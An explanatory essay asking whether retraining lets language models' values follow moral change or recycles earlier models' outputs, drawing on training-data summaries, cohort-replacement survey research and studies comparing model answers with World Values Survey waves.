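# Does periodic retraining let AI values follow moral change, or does it recycle the models' own outputs?

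## What does it mean for a model's values to follow moral change?

A large language model produces text by repeatedly predicting what is likely to come next. People ask these models about work, family, politics and medicine, and the answers favour some values over others even when the question does not mention morality. Developers replace these models every few months. Retraining, which means training a new version on updated data, gives a model's values a chance to change.

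Moral change is a lasting shift in what a population judges right or wrong, whether or not the shift is an improvement. Some of it happens through cohort replacement, in which older people die and younger people with different views take their place. New model versions might likewise replace old ones and bring different views. But earlier models now write, select or influence a growing share of the text that later models learn from, so a new version might instead inherit the old one's views.

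### How a model comes to express values

In pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, the model learns to predict text from a corpus, the body of text that the developer has assembled. The corpus for GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026, contains more than ten trillion tokens (words or parts of words), according to OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026). The corpus includes web pages, reference works, source code and synthetic data (training data produced by a model instead of a person).

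A model can pick up a moral position from its training text even if nobody deliberately put one there. *Ethical and social risks of harm from Language Models* (Weidinger, Mellor and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a model that defines a family as a man and a woman who marry and have children. The model learns this definition as a pattern in the text, and its answer passes on the norm the pattern carries. The paper also gives a technical reason why the model can favor a common view more strongly than the text does. If the software always picks the most probable next word, it produces the most common view every time, rather than in proportion to how many people hold it.

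Pretraining alone, though, does not commit a model to one position. *From Model Training to Model Raising* (2025) calls the stage "largely value-agnostic" because it leaves a model with a jumble of perspectives. Which perspective appears depends heavily on the prompt.

Post-training, the later stages of training, turns the jumble into an assistant with a recognisable manner. Developers show the model example answers (supervised fine-tuning) and then reward it for the kinds of answers that raters prefer. Some also use written principles. Anthropic (2026) states that it gave Claude Sonnet 5.5 substantial post-training so that the model's behaviour would match the values in Claude's constitution, which sets out how the company's models should behave.

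Dierking, Shapira and Boehmer (2026), in *What Is Lost in Post-Training?*, give the standard formula for the result that reward-based post-training aims at. For two possible answers, A and B, it reduces to this:

```
odds of A over B after post-training =
  odds of A over B after pretraining × exp(β × (reward of A − reward of B))
```

The larger the number β, the weaker the penalty for departing from the pretrained model. Suppose raters slightly prefer A, so the reward gap is 0.1. Training then multiplies the odds of A by about 2.7 if β is 10 and by about 148 if β is 50, which turns the raters' slight preference into near-certainty in the model.

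Newer text enters the formula through the pretrained odds. Suppose a fresh corpus moves those odds from even to three to one in favour of a newer view, while the ratings still favour the older view by 0.1 with β at 50. The model's final odds are then about fifty to one in favour of the older view. These numbers are only illustrative, and real training only approximates the formula. But retraining on fresh text can change what a model has learned and leave its answers mostly unchanged, unless the ratings or the principles change too.

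### What a new version replaces

A model's training cutoff is the date after which its pretraining corpus contains little or no text. Anthropic's developer documentation distinguishes this date from the date through which a model's knowledge is reliable. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, the training data ran through July 2025, but the reliable knowledge ran only through January 2025. The gap probably exists because people keep writing about an event for months afterwards. If so, the same delay should affect moral change, and the corpus will contain little text about a view that spread in the last six months before the cutoff.

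A new version of a model is not always trained on newer text, either. A developer can keep the old weights (the numbers that store what a model has learned) and train them further. *SEA-LION-v4.8* (2026) describes models whose developers continued pretraining two of Nvidia's Nemotron 3 base models to strengthen Southeast Asian languages, while trying to preserve their existing abilities. A developer can also leave the pretrained model alone and redo only the post-training. *Represented but misread* (2026) describes three separate lines of post-training that start from the same pretrained base of the open model OLMo 3 7B, so the three resulting models behave differently but share one pretraining corpus and one cutoff.

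A new version of a commercial model may not have learned from newer data. According to Anthropic's *How up-to-date is Claude's training data?*, Claude Opus 4.7, Opus 4.8 and Fable 5 all learned from data up to January 2026. If Opus 4.8 answers a moral question differently from Opus 4.7, newer public text is unlikely to be the reason, and a change in post-training is more likely.

Training a new model from scratch replaces more, but still not everything. OpenAI states that GPT-6 Astra is neither a modification nor a fine-tune of a prior model, and it says the same of the earlier models in its *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-5.2* (2026) and *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-5.5* (2026). The European Commission's *General FAQ* explains that developers must publish such summaries by the time a model reaches the EU market. Together, the three summaries give a rare view of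 what passes from one version to the next.

| Model | On the EU market | Period of web crawl | Latest data | Models OpenAI names as sources of synthetic data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 11 December 2025 | about 2018 to August 2025 | August 2025 | GPT-5, o-series, GPT-4 family |
| GPT-5.5 | 23 April 2026 | about 2018 to December 2025 | February 2026 | GPT-5.4 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 3 September 2026 | about March 2013 to May 2026 | 6 August 2026 | GPT-5.4, GPT-5.5, GPT-5.6 |

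Between GPT-5.5 and GPT-6 Astra, the crawl's end date moved forward by five months and its start date moved back by about five years. This differs from human generations, where people's views leave the population's average when they die. A web page from 2014 counts as much as one from this year unless the developer removes it or gives it less weight.

The last column matters for whether models inherit old values, because each model learned partly from its predecessors' output. OpenAI does not state how large that part was. It lists the purposes of the data from its specialised models as instruction following, reasoning, coding, multimodal understanding, safety and evaluation. Most of these have little to do with moral opinion, with safety the clearest exception.

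### The warnings of 2021

*On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* (Bender, Gebru and colleagues, 2021) observes that social movements work partly through language, introducing new words and framings to contest the accepted ones. A model trained on older text would carry the older, less inclusive understanding into whatever people built on it, a risk the paper calls "value-lock". Its example of changing text is Wikipedia. As the Black Lives Matter movement grew, editors covered more shootings of Black people, wrote the articles sooner after the events, and created or updated articles on earlier cases. A corpus from before the movement would therefore describe the same events differently from one collected after it.

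They doubted that retraining could keep up, and some of their reasons hold up better than others. They thought that even large corporations probably could not afford to retrain fully often enough. OpenAI has since released three models in nine months that it describes as new, which is strong evidence against that claim, although it is unclear from its statements how much the three have in common. They also worried that new framings would get lost in the volume of data, and with ten trillion tokens and a crawl that goes back to 2013, that problem looks no smaller now. Finally, they pointed out that movements the media ignore leave little text behind, which retraining cannot fix.

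In the same year Weidinger and colleagues argued that developers must continually update a model with broader and newer data, unless they want it to represent one community at one time. They cited evidence that models are worse at predicting text newer than their training data, and that updating a model helps but making it larger does not. Their examples of moral change were changes in how people use words. People once called doctors and lawyers "he" by default and now also use "she" and "they", and "queer" went from a slur to a name that many people choose for themselves.

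A few paragraphs later in the same passage, Weidinger and colleagues describe how models could perpetuate certain norms, people could adopt those norms in their own language, and the norms would then become more prominent in the data for future models. They present this as a possibility, without evidence that it had happened. But it is a problem for their proposed remedy of continual updating, because updating is how the model's influence would get back into the model.

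### Two claims and three routes

Value lock-in is a state in which one set of values becomes dominant and very hard to change. A feedback loop is a cycle in which models learn from people, influence them, and learn from the result. Lock-in could happen without a loop, for instance if everyone relied on a model that nobody updated, and a loop need not end in lock-in, since people may change their minds faster than models draw them back to their old values.

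The 2021 papers leave two claims to test. The first is that retraining brings new moral views into models, because people's judgements change, their writing reflects the change, and the next version answers accordingly. The second is that retraining returns old views, because the next version learns from material that earlier versions shaped. Both could be true, on different topics or to different degrees.

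Old values can return in a retrained model by three routes. Models write text that enters later corpora. Developers also use existing models to write, rate or select post-training examples. Anthropic's *Claude’s new constitution*, for instance, describes Claude producing training data and ranking possible responses for future versions. Finally, models influence people's opinions, so text that a person writes unaided can still carry a model's values into the next corpus.

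AI can also influence people's values between rounds of training. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026) considers personal assistants that each build up a record of their user's values. Because the record averages over the past, it lags behind the user's current values. In the paper's mathematical model, a trusted assistant pulls the user back toward that record. The paper singles out value lock-in as the danger when the assistant's alignment does not adapt.

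### A model's stance and its picture of public opinion

Testing either claim requires deciding which of a model's answers count as its values. A model expresses a stance when it answers whether eating meat is wrong, but it makes a prediction about a population when it answers what share of Germans under thirty think so. Training on newer text could improve the prediction without changing the stance.

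Dierking and colleagues trained copies of three models (GPT-4.1 mini, Llama-3.1 and Gemma-4) on multiple-choice questions about everyday decisions. Each question had two reasonable options that expressed opposite ends of a cultural value, such as individualism and collectivism. For each of six such values, they trained copies toward one end or the other, leaving all questions about work and family out of the training. Well before the end of the first pass through the training data, the models' default answers had shifted to the trained side on nearly all the unseen questions, including some where the original model had leaned the other way.

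The models also lost the ability to take the opposite side on request, but more slowly. In most of these failures, the model also failed to recognise which answer expressed the requested view; refusal to follow the instruction explained only a small share. Training the models on recognition alone then restored much of the lost ability and left their default answers mostly unchanged. So post-training can damage a model's understanding of other people's views as well as set its own stance, and the two can change separately.

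Dierking and colleagues deliberately pushed in one direction and do not claim that their setup resembles the training of commercial models, which combines many aims. Recognising the answer that fits a view also does not amount to knowing how many people hold it. Even so, if a model correctly predicts this year's surveys, newer opinion has reached its corpus, but its own answers need a separate test.

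### Following opinion and making progress

A model's values follow moral change if they shift as people's moral opinions shift, whether or not those opinions improve. *ProgressGym* (Qiu, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) describes moral progress as societal improvement in moral beliefs and practices, and gives the abolition of slavery as an example. If a developer in 1700 had retrained a model every year on the newspapers and sermons of a slave-trading port, the model would have defended the trade, and its views would have hardened if local opinion did. A record of what people think is enough for a model to follow moral change, but progress requires some standard for telling which changes are improvements, and the record does not supply one.

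Qiu and colleagues go further and argue that a model that only follows moral change tends to reinforce the status quo. That seems plausible where a model repeats the majority's view to a very large number of people, some of whom might otherwise have listened to a dissenting minority. A model might also hold the better view without having followed anyone, because a developer could write principles that are ahead of public opinion. Tomašev and colleagues do not take a side. In their theoretical model, people do better when their values fit their surroundings, but they do not claim that such values are right, and they note that resisting some social processes may at times be morally necessary.

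Even if a model's values should simply follow moral change, it is unclear whose opinions they should follow. Populations change at different speeds and sometimes in opposite directions, so a model with one default stance cannot follow them all. In pretraining, it can learn the opinions of people who write online. Bender and colleagues noted that internet text overrepresents young people and residents of developed countries. GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, learned from pages that Reddit users had linked to, and in a 2016 Pew survey 64% of American Reddit users were between 18 and 29. On questions where the young and old disagree, such a model's views could change before those of society as a whole.

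## Did human values change because generations were replaced?

Part of the hope for retraining comes from a comparison with cohort replacement, in which younger generations take the place of older ones. This can shift a society's average judgement even if nobody changes their mind. If human values had changed only in this way, replacing models regularly might be enough to keep their values changing too. But people also change their minds, so a society's morals could change even if its members never died. Survey researchers have spent decades separating these two processes, mostly with American data, and have found that how much each contributes depends heavily on the topic.

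### How researchers separate turnover from changes of mind

Suppose that over ten years 10% of a population dies and an equal number of young adults joins it. Of those who died, 30% supported some practice; of those who joined, 70% do. Replacement then adds:

```
share replaced × (newcomers' support − leavers' support)
= 0.10 × (70 − 30)
= 4 points
```

If support in the whole population rose by 20 points, the other 16 came from changes of mind among people who were present throughout. Those people make up 90% of the population, so support among them must have risen by almost 18 points. Replacement at this rate could have added at most 10 points, and only if everyone who died had opposed the practice and everyone who joined supported it.

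In practice, researchers mostly use repeated surveys to estimate how much of a change in values comes from generational replacement. The best-known American one is the General Social Survey, for which the University of Chicago has questioned a new sample of adults every year or two since 1972. Researchers can compare the answers of a birth cohort, such as people born in the 1940s, across several decades. If every cohort's answers stay steady while the national average changes, generational replacement is causing the change.

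American opinion about communist books is a nearly pure example of change through generational replacement. In 1972, 42% of Americans wanted public libraries to ban such books, according to The Economist's *Societies change their minds faster than people do*. The figure was 55% among people born before 1928, 37% among those aged 27 to 44 and 25% among those aged 26 or younger. By 2019 only a quarter of Americans favoured a ban, yet each of these cohorts held almost the same views as in 1972. The national figure had fallen largely because most of the older people had died.

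Tracking an age group instead of a birth cohort can mislead, because the group's members change. Lee and Mutz (2018) note that support for same-sex marriage among Americans aged 18 to 34 rose from 47% in 2006 to 71% in 2014. Everyone aged 18 to 25 in 2014 had been under 18 in 2006, so nearly half of the group was new, and the rise can't be read simply as young people changing their minds.

When both processes are at work, researchers often use a method that the sociologist Glen Firebaugh published in 1989. Kranjac and Wagmiller (2021), in *Attitudinal Change, Cohort Replacement, and the Liberalization of Attitudes about Same-sex Relationships*, explain and apply it. They fit a straight-line model that predicts a person's answer from the year of birth and the year of the survey, and then calculate:

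```
cohort replacement =
  difference per year of birth × rise in the average year of birth

change within cohorts =
  change per survey year × number of years
```

Neither part isolates a single effect, because a person's age is the survey year minus the birth year. If young adults are tolerant only because they are young, and will become less tolerant as they age, the method still counts their tolerance as a difference between cohorts. Kranjac and Wagmiller acknowledge that the replacement part mixes the effects of cohort and age, and the within-cohort part mixes the effects of time and age.

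### Same-sex relationships and gender roles

Kranjac and Wagmiller analysed 39,772 answers to a General Social Survey question about sexual relations between two adults of the same sex, counting only "not wrong at all" as acceptance. Acceptance rose from 11.8% in 1973 to 58.3% in 2018, and nearly all of the increase came after 1990. They divided the increase as follows.

| Period | Points from cohort replacement | Points from change within cohorts |
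|---|---|---|
| 1973–1991 | 4.8 | −4.6 |
| 1991–2002 | 4.9 | 9.6 |
| 2002–2018 | 8.2 | 21.0 |
| Whole period | 17.4 | 27.2 |

The parts do not add up exactly to the observed change because the method fits a straight line to an uneven series. (The article's text gives the total rise as 37 points, apparently by mistake, since its own start and end figures are 46.5 points apart.) Other versions of the calculation raised the share due to replacement from 37% to about 45%, but change within cohorts still accounted for more.

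Until 1991 the national average hardly changed, because newer cohorts were more accepting than the ones they replaced but existing cohorts were becoming less accepting at about the same rate. After 1991 existing cohorts became more accepting too. From 2002 to 2018 replacement added about 5 points a decade and change within cohorts added about 13, close to the invented example above.

Why so many adults changed their minds is harder to establish. Kranjac and Wagmiller list several candidates, but do not claim to have isolated the effect of any of them: public argument moved from religion towards civil rights, more gay people lived openly, and states began to legalise same-sex marriage. Lee and Mutz explain why it is hard to isolate the effect even of personal contact, which seems the most obvious cause. People who know someone gay are more supportive, but gay people may come out mainly to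 acquaintances they expect to be accepting. The change can also reverse. The statistician Downey, in *Sexual morality*, finds that opposition to same-sex relations fell by almost 50 points in 30 years and has increased a little since 2020.

Americans' attitudes to gender roles, by contrast, became steadily more egalitarian from the 1970s to the mid-1990s and then changed little, according to Cotter, Hermsen and Vanneman's *The End of the Gender Revolution?* (2011). Cohort replacement explains about half of the change between 1974 and 1994. Younger cohorts kept replacing older ones after 1994, but replacement shifts average attitudes only as long as the newcomers' views differ from those of the people they replace.

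By the 2010s, the generations no longer differed much on some questions. *Convergence or Divergence?* (Scarborough, Fessenden and Sin, 2021) compared American generations between 1977 and 2018. Baby boomers, Generation X and millennials had come to similar views on whether men should go out to work while women look after the home, and only people born before the baby boom remained clearly more traditional. Baby boomers were slightly more supportive of women's leadership than the two younger generations, but younger generations were still consistently more supportive of working mothers. Where generations have converged, replacement will change attitudes little once the oldest have died, which probably explains some of the plateau.

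Newer cohorts also differ from older ones partly because they contain different kinds of people. When Kranjac and Wagmiller controlled for education, religious attendance, political views and several other characteristics, the contribution of generational replacement to acceptance of same-sex relationships fell by 46%. *Beyond the Stalled Gender Revolution*, an analysis of 45,125 survey answers from 1977 to 2016, attributes almost 78% of the differences between cohorts in gender attitudes, but only 32% of the change over time, to changes in the population's make-up. The rest of the change over time must have happened among many kinds of people at once.

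Attitudes to same-sex relationships are unusual, so generalising from them would be a mistake. Rosenfeld, in *Moving a Mountain*, measured typical rates of change across American opinion surveys and found that most attitudes were fairly stable, with same-sex marriage among a small group of rapidly changing exceptions. The Economist concludes that American opinion overall became more liberal mostly through generational replacement. Hout (2022), in *America's Liberal Social Climate and Trends*, examined 283 variables and found a more mixed picture. Americans born in the 1980s and 1990s were more liberal than those born before 1930 on 60% of the variables and more conservative on 5%. But views within cohorts also became more liberal on 48% of them and more conservative on 11%. These percentages do not measure how far views moved on each variable, so Hout's findings are compatible with The Economist's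 conclusion if the shifts within cohorts were mostly small.

### Do adults change their views for good?

A cohort's average cannot show whether its members changed their minds lastingly or merely answered differently that year. To find out, interviewers have to go back to the same people. Kiley and Vaisey (2020), in *Measuring Stability and Change in Personal Culture Using Panel Data*, used General Social Survey panels from 2006 to 2014, in which the same adults answered three times over four years. They compared two models of what happens between interviews:

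```
active updating:
  answer now = previous answer + new influences

settled dispositions:
  answer now = personal baseline + passing influences
```

In the active updating model, a change in someone's views lasts, whereas in the settled dispositions model people drift back to where they started. A third interview can distinguish the two. If someone answers yes and then no, the "no" predicts the third answer better if the person is updating, but both earlier answers predict it equally well if the person has a settled disposition.

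Of 2,259 people asked whether a woman who became pregnant through rape should be able to get a legal abortion, 257 changed their answer between the first and second interviews. If all of these changes were temporary, about half of the 257, or 129, would be expected to give the new answer again at the third interview, but 147 did. Kiley and Vaisey take the surplus of 18 people, less than 1% of the sample, as the evidence of lasting change. That may be too low. If everyone who changed lastingly kept the new answer and the rest split evenly, the number of lasting changers would be about 37, still only 1.6% of the sample.

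Of 183 questions about attitudes and behaviour, 75 showed no evidence of lasting change. On most questions, less than 1% of people seemed to change lastingly in two years, and the share never exceeded 5%. Some of the strongest results did not really reflect changes in people's underlying attitudes. Confidence in the executive branch ranked highest, but only because of the panel in which a new president took office between the first two interviews.

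Questions about gay rights were the clear exception. Answers to all six showed evidence of lasting change, which Kiley and Vaisey connect with the issue's prominence at the time. Public opinion on legalising marijuana had also shifted a great deal, but they found little lasting change in individuals and concluded that cohort replacement explained most of the shift. They suggest that public attention is limited, so in any one period only a few beliefs can change as fast as those about gay rights did.

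Race is harder to classify. In 1972, over 40% of American adults supported a law against interracial marriage, and three decades later the view had become so rare that the survey dropped the question. Answers to more than half of the race questions in the panels showed no evidence of updating, which would suggest replacement. But people answered many of them so inconsistently that Kiley and Vaisey hesitate to call the views either settled or changing. The panels also ended in 2014, and over the next six years the share of white adults who saw discrimination against Black Americans as a problem grew more than cohort replacement would predict.

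The method would miss a moral change in which everyone moved the same distance in the same direction between interviews, because the statistical model would include that movement in its constant term and not count it as updating. Random mistakes in answering also make lasting change harder to detect. Kiley and Vaisey acknowledge both problems. Four years is also a short time to observe people reconsidering their beliefs.

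Surveys that follow the same people for longer find more change in their views. *Quantifying the Importance of Change for Understanding Differences in Personal Culture*, by Edelmann, Kiley and colleagues, summarises a 2023 reply by the sociologist Philipp Lersch, who used surveys from five countries that followed people for 3 to 36 years. A model in which each person's views follow their own straight line over time fitted 297 of 428 questions best, while a model of settled dispositions fitted 112 best. However, views moved only about 0.07 standard deviations over ten years.

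If opinions follow a bell curve and everyone moves 0.07 standard deviations in the same direction over a decade, an evenly divided population ends up at about 53 to 47. That three-point change is close to the four points that generational replacement added in the example at the start. Usually people move in both directions, and much of the movement cancels out. But modest changes of mind can rival replacement when they go in the same direction, as they did on gay rights for more than two decades.

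Edelmann, Kiley, Vaisey and colleagues argue that asking whether adults change is the wrong question, because with enough people and time the answer is nearly always yes. They instead measured how much of the lasting difference between people came from change during the survey period. Across 609 questions from seven surveys in five countries, change was common but generally accounted for a small share of that difference. That share was smaller among American college graduates than among those without a degree.

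Older people also change their views. Kiley and Vaisey found 22 questions on which age made a consistent difference. People aged 30 or under updated more on most of them, but older respondents updated more on eight, including whether ageing parents should live with their children. Danigelis, Hardy and Cutler (2007) examined 25 General Social Surveys from 1972 to 2004 and found significant change within cohorts both at ages 18 to 39 and at 60 and over.

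Generational replacement therefore explains a good deal of moral change in the United States, particularly slow change that attracts little attention. It does not explain the fastest change on record there, in which millions of adults changed their minds.

### Generations of people and versions of models

The formula for replacement also applies to models, but with the sizes of its two factors reversed. Among people, only a small share is replaced in any decade, while the gap between newcomers and leavers can be wide. When a developer moves its users to a new model version, almost all of them change over within months, so the effect on values depends on the gap between the versions. If the old model defended a practice in 30% of its answers and the new one does so in 35%, support rises by five points, more than a decade of human turnover achieved in the example. If the two versions express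 the same views, replacement changes nothing, however often it happens.

Models can also go through something roughly like a change of mind, when a developer repeats post-training on the same pretrained model. An American who came to support same-sex marriage might have been responding to a friend, an argument or a change in the law. But a model's answers change in post-training because its developer chose new examples, ratings or principles, and the developer may or may not have been responding to anything in society.

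Generational turnover changes average opinion partly because people with older views drop out of the population. Support for banning communist books could fall to a quarter because the people who most wanted the ban were no longer counted. If pollsters had pooled the 1972 answers equally with the new ones, the figure would have been about a third. A successor model learns from something closer to the pooled answers, because its training data keeps most of its predecessor's corpus and adds each year's new text.

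Newcomers also grow up in different conditions. Kiley and Vaisey conclude that most Americans have settled views on gender, family and race by the age of 18, so what a cohort contributes depends heavily on its childhood and adolescence. Children learn some of the old views from parents and teachers in older cohorts. Yet Kranjac and Wagmiller found each new cohort more accepting of same-sex relationships than the one before, so its members must have learned something their elders had not taught them. The researchers suggest that growing up when approval was more widespread and gay people more visible may have contributed.

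A new model version is also exposed to new conditions, through recent text. But some of its training can come directly from the model it will replace, as with OpenAI's summaries. This is somewhat like a parent teaching a child, and how similar it is depends on how much of the new model's learning about moral questions comes from earlier models.

People who come of age together also disagree with one another. The sociologist Karl Mannheim, whose theory of generations underlies much of this research, distinguished a birth cohort from the groups within it that respond differently to the same events. *Discourse of Generations* applies this distinction to same-sex marriage and finds that a cohort's influence depends on a person's social position within it, so attitudes change unevenly across the population. Some members of a cohort can firmly hold a new view while others reject it and many have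 not thought about it, and those who hold it can go on arguing with the rest for decades.

A new model, by contrast, is one of a few widely used systems, and each gives its default answer to a very large number of people. Competing developers provide some variety, and a model can describe other views if a user asks, but the range is much narrower than in a human cohort. In 1990 only 13.6% of American adults thought there was nothing wrong with same-sex relations. The national average had barely moved in 17 years, although younger cohorts were already more accepting. A model that defaulted to the majority view would have given it to nearly everyone who asked, including the young people whose cohorts were about to change the average.

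## Does newer training text give a model newer values?

Suppose a corpus contains twenty years of text, with the same amount from each year, and 40% of the passages that take a position on some practice support it. Opinion then changes, and 60% of such passages in the next year's text are supportive. If the developer adds the new year and keeps everything else, the share across the corpus becomes:

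```
(20 × 40 + 1 × 60) / 21 = 41%
```

Support rose by 20 points in new writing but by only one point in the corpus. If new writing stayed at 60%, the corpus would take nineteen more years to reach 50%. A model that repeated the average of its corpus would follow a moral change decades late.

The calculation probably exaggerates the delay because the web has grown. If the amount of text had increased by 20% a year, the newest year would make up about 17% of the corpus instead of 5%, and support would reach 43%. Developers can also drop old pages or train on recent ones several times.

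A model does not have to average its corpus, either. It learns to predict each passage from the words around it, and those words often reveal the passage's approximate date, for instance by naming a president or a phone. A model could learn that writers in 1995 and 2025 tended to hold different views, and give the later view to someone who asks today. So the age of the text matters, but so does the period a model's answers reflect when nobody mentions a date.

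### How old is the text in a web crawl?

Much of the text that models learn from comes from Common Crawl, a non-profit that has published large archives of web pages since 2008. An archive's date is when Common Crawl's software visited the pages, which people may have written long before. *Privacy at Scale* (2020) gives Common Crawl's own figures for the May 2019 archive, which held 2.65 billion pages. Of these, 825 million had addresses that no earlier archive contained, so more than two thirds were repeat visits. Some of those pages had presumably changed since the last visit, and some of the new addresses probably led to old writing.

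*Documenting Large Webtext Corpora* (2021) estimates the age of the pages in C4, a corpus filtered from Common Crawl. The researchers took a random million addresses and looked up when the Internet Archive, which saves copies of web pages, first recorded each one. They estimated that 92% of the pages were written between 2011 and 2019, and that a noticeable amount of the rest were written 10 to 20 years before the crawl. These dates are rough because the Internet Archive had recorded only about 65% of the addresses in C4, and it sometimes records a page months after it appears, which makes the page look newer than it is. The 92% covers nine years, so it does not show how much of the text came from the last year or two.

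Researchers can date Wikipedia text more exactly, because they can tell which version of an article a copy contains. *Dated Data* (2024) found that a Common Crawl archive from 2023 contained many versions of Wikipedia articles dating back to 2016, probably because other websites copy articles without updating them. RedPajama, an open corpus for training language models, includes a recent copy taken directly from Wikipedia, but more than 80% of its Wikipedia documents were versions from before 2023, and the older versions often appeared more than once.

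A newer corpus would include the Wikipedia articles that editors rewrote as Black Lives Matter grew, but it could also include several copies of the older versions.

How a developer removes duplicates therefore affects how much old text counts. *RedPajama* (2024) describes removing duplicates from the second version of its corpus by working from the newest crawl back to the oldest. A page unchanged since 2014 would then count once instead of once for every crawl that visited it. But the surviving copy would come from the newest of those crawls, so the corpus would look more recent than its text is. The number of unique documents also dropped suddenly for crawls between 2014 and 2017. The developers think this happened because Common Crawl used a different list of starting addresses in those years, so the drop probably doesn't mean people were writing less.

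*Teuken-7B-Base & Teuken-7B-Instruct* (2024) lists the 60 web crawls that its developers used to train a European language model. Of these, 41 date from 2018 to 2021. Twelve are from 2018 alone, compared with 11 from 2022 and 2023 together. If every crawl had contributed the same amount of text, the midpoint of the text by crawl date would be in 2019, four years before the latest crawl. The actual midpoint may be earlier, because the developers say that the few crawls from 2014 to 2016 were often larger.

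A change in the mix of sources can shift the views in a corpus even when public opinion stays the same. Suppose support for a practice is 70% in newspapers and 40% on discussion forums. If the two supply equal amounts of text, support in the corpus is 55%. If the developer signs agreements with publishers and newspapers then supply three quarters of the text, support rises to 62.5% although no writer has changed their mind. *Large Language Model Psychometrics* (2025), a review of research that applies psychological tests to models, reports that pretraining data often contains biased opinions, which can amplify political polarisation in models. A developer who adds new text and new sources at the same time could easily mistake a change of sources for a moral change.

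### Comparing a model's answers with surveys

The date of a crawl is a poor guide to what a model learned, so researchers have compared models' answers with surveys from different years. Three recent tests rely wholly or partly on the World Values Survey, a survey of people around the world on religion, politics, family and morality, carried out in seven waves since 1981. Wave 5 ran from 2005 to 2009, wave 6 from 2010 to 2014, and wave 7 from 2017 to about 2022.

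In all three tests, researchers showed a model a survey question and asked what percentage of people would choose each answer. Earlier research had found that stated percentages match human opinion better than asking for a single answer many times. The researchers then measured how far the model's percentages were from the real ones. Two of the tests use the same kind of distance, which takes the order of the answers into account:

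```
distance =
  sum of the gaps in cumulative share at each step of the scale
  ÷ (number of options − 1)
```

*ChronoCulture* (Saha, Khurana and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a question on whether army rule is a good or bad way to govern Bangladesh. In 1996, 1.0% said very good, 5.8% fairly good, 23.1% fairly bad and 70.1% very bad. In 2018, the figures were 13.1%, 25.9%, 22.2% and 38.9%. The cumulative share for an option is the percentage of people who chose that option or an earlier one. For the first three options, the cumulative shares in the two years differ by 12.1, 32.2 and 31.3 points. The average difference is about 25 points, or a distance of 0.25 on a scale from 0 to 1. On a question with only two answers, a distance of 0.25 would mean that a quarter of the population had moved from one answer to the other.

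"Very bad" was the most common answer in both years, so a test that compared only the most common answers would have shown no change. The most common answer stayed the same on 68% of the questions where opinion had shifted.

### Which survey year do the answers fit best?

Liu, Kaneko and Chu (2025), in *On the Alignment of Large Language Models with Global Human Opinion*, used 75 questions that appeared in waves 5, 6 and 7. Their score is one minus the average distance, so 1 would be a perfect match. GPT-5 and the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 both scored highest on wave 7, where scores also varied least between countries. Liu and colleagues suggest that the people who rated answers during post-training held recent views, or that mobile internet and social media had made recent opinion easier to collect.

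However, they compared only countries that each model fitted reasonably well. They calculated how closely average human opinion matched opinion in each country, and kept the countries where the model's score was within 0.02 of that benchmark. This left six countries for GPT-5 (Argentina, Hong Kong, Japan, South Korea, Taiwan and Uruguay) and seven for DeepSeek-R1. Three other models had fewer than five such countries, so the researchers excluded those models.

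The filter selected countries using wave 7 itself, which favours wave 7 in the comparison. Some countries will pass because a model's answers happen to be close to their most recent survey, and there is no reason to expect the same chance match with a survey from 2006. The filter could also explain why scores varied less in wave 7. The researchers could remove the problem by choosing countries using half of the questions and comparing the waves using the other half.

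The prompt matters too. The standard version named no country or year and asked for percentages based on the model's "understanding of how humans may respond", so the model would have given one set of answers, which the researchers compared with every country and wave. If the score rises from wave 5 to wave 7, the surveyed populations moved towards those answers. The model may have learned recent opinion, or those countries may have been moving towards a view it would have expressed anyway.

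Saha and colleagues covered many more countries and questions by combining the World Values Survey with the International Social Survey Programme, which repeats questions on topics such as religion and gender roles about once a decade. Their data had 408 questions, 72 countries and 10,360 pairs, each matching an older and a newer year for the same question in the same country. They asked six models, including GPT-5.4, for predictions both with and without specifying a year.

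To avoid testing a model on countries it had learned nothing about, they kept the 75% of question-country pairs where the model's undated answer came closest to the survey results from any year. Unlike Liu and colleagues' filter, this one does not favour the newest survey. The undated answers were closest to the newest survey in only 46–48% of cases, depending on the model, to the oldest in 37–38%, and to one in between in the rest.

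These figures need to be compared with chance, which depends on how many survey years a question has. A random pick gives the newest year half the time when there are two, but a fifth of the time when there are five. Saha and colleagues calculated the chance figures for Llama-3.3-70B, an open model from Meta. With two survey years, the model's answers were closest to the newest in 54.6% of cases, against 50% by chance. With three or more, they were closest to the newest in 36.3% of cases, against 30.9% by chance. Across both groups, the figure was about 46%, against about 41% by chance, so the model's answers leaned only slightly towards the newest survey.

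That small lean probably understates how recent the answers were. Opinion had hardly changed in a quarter of the 10,360 pairs, and for those questions the closest year is nearly random. Even if the closest year were random for half of the questions, the newest survey would have to be the closest for about 51% of the others to produce the overall 46%, which is still not a strong preference.

*Accurate in space, unreliable in time* (Daryani, Bogen and Daepp, 2026) used ten questions from the World Values Survey, on subjects such as abortion, homosexuality, trust in other people and the importance of God. A country's answers place it on a map with two axes. One runs from traditional to secular values, and the other from survival values, which stress economic and physical security, to self-expression values, which stress tolerance, equality and participation.

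The researchers placed 40 countries on the map at each survey between about 1999 and 2023. They then asked Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.6 Flash and Qwen3.6-Plus the same questions about each country, ten times each, and plotted the average answers on the same map. When the prompt named a country but no year, the models placed it 0.15 to 0.24 units from its latest surveyed position. For comparison, the average country is 0.40 units from the centre of the map.

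Values had moved measurably in 36 of the 40 countries. Averaged over these countries, every model's answers were closest to the latest survey, as Liu and colleagues had found. But when the researchers looked at each country separately, the latest survey was the closest match in only 36% of countries for Claude and 42% for GPT-5.5, and in about 57% for Gemini and Qwen. On average, the best-fitting survey was older than the latest one by 7.0 years for Claude, 6.0 for GPT-5.5, 4.7 for Qwen and 4.5 for Gemini.

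An average and a count can disagree in this way because countries with larger differences in fit affect the average more. Suppose an older survey fits better by 0.01 in two countries and the newest fits better by 0.20 in a third. The newest survey then fits clearly better on average but worse in two of the three countries. Countries whose values moved a long way can dominate the average that Daryani and colleagues report, but every country counts equally when they look for each country's best year.

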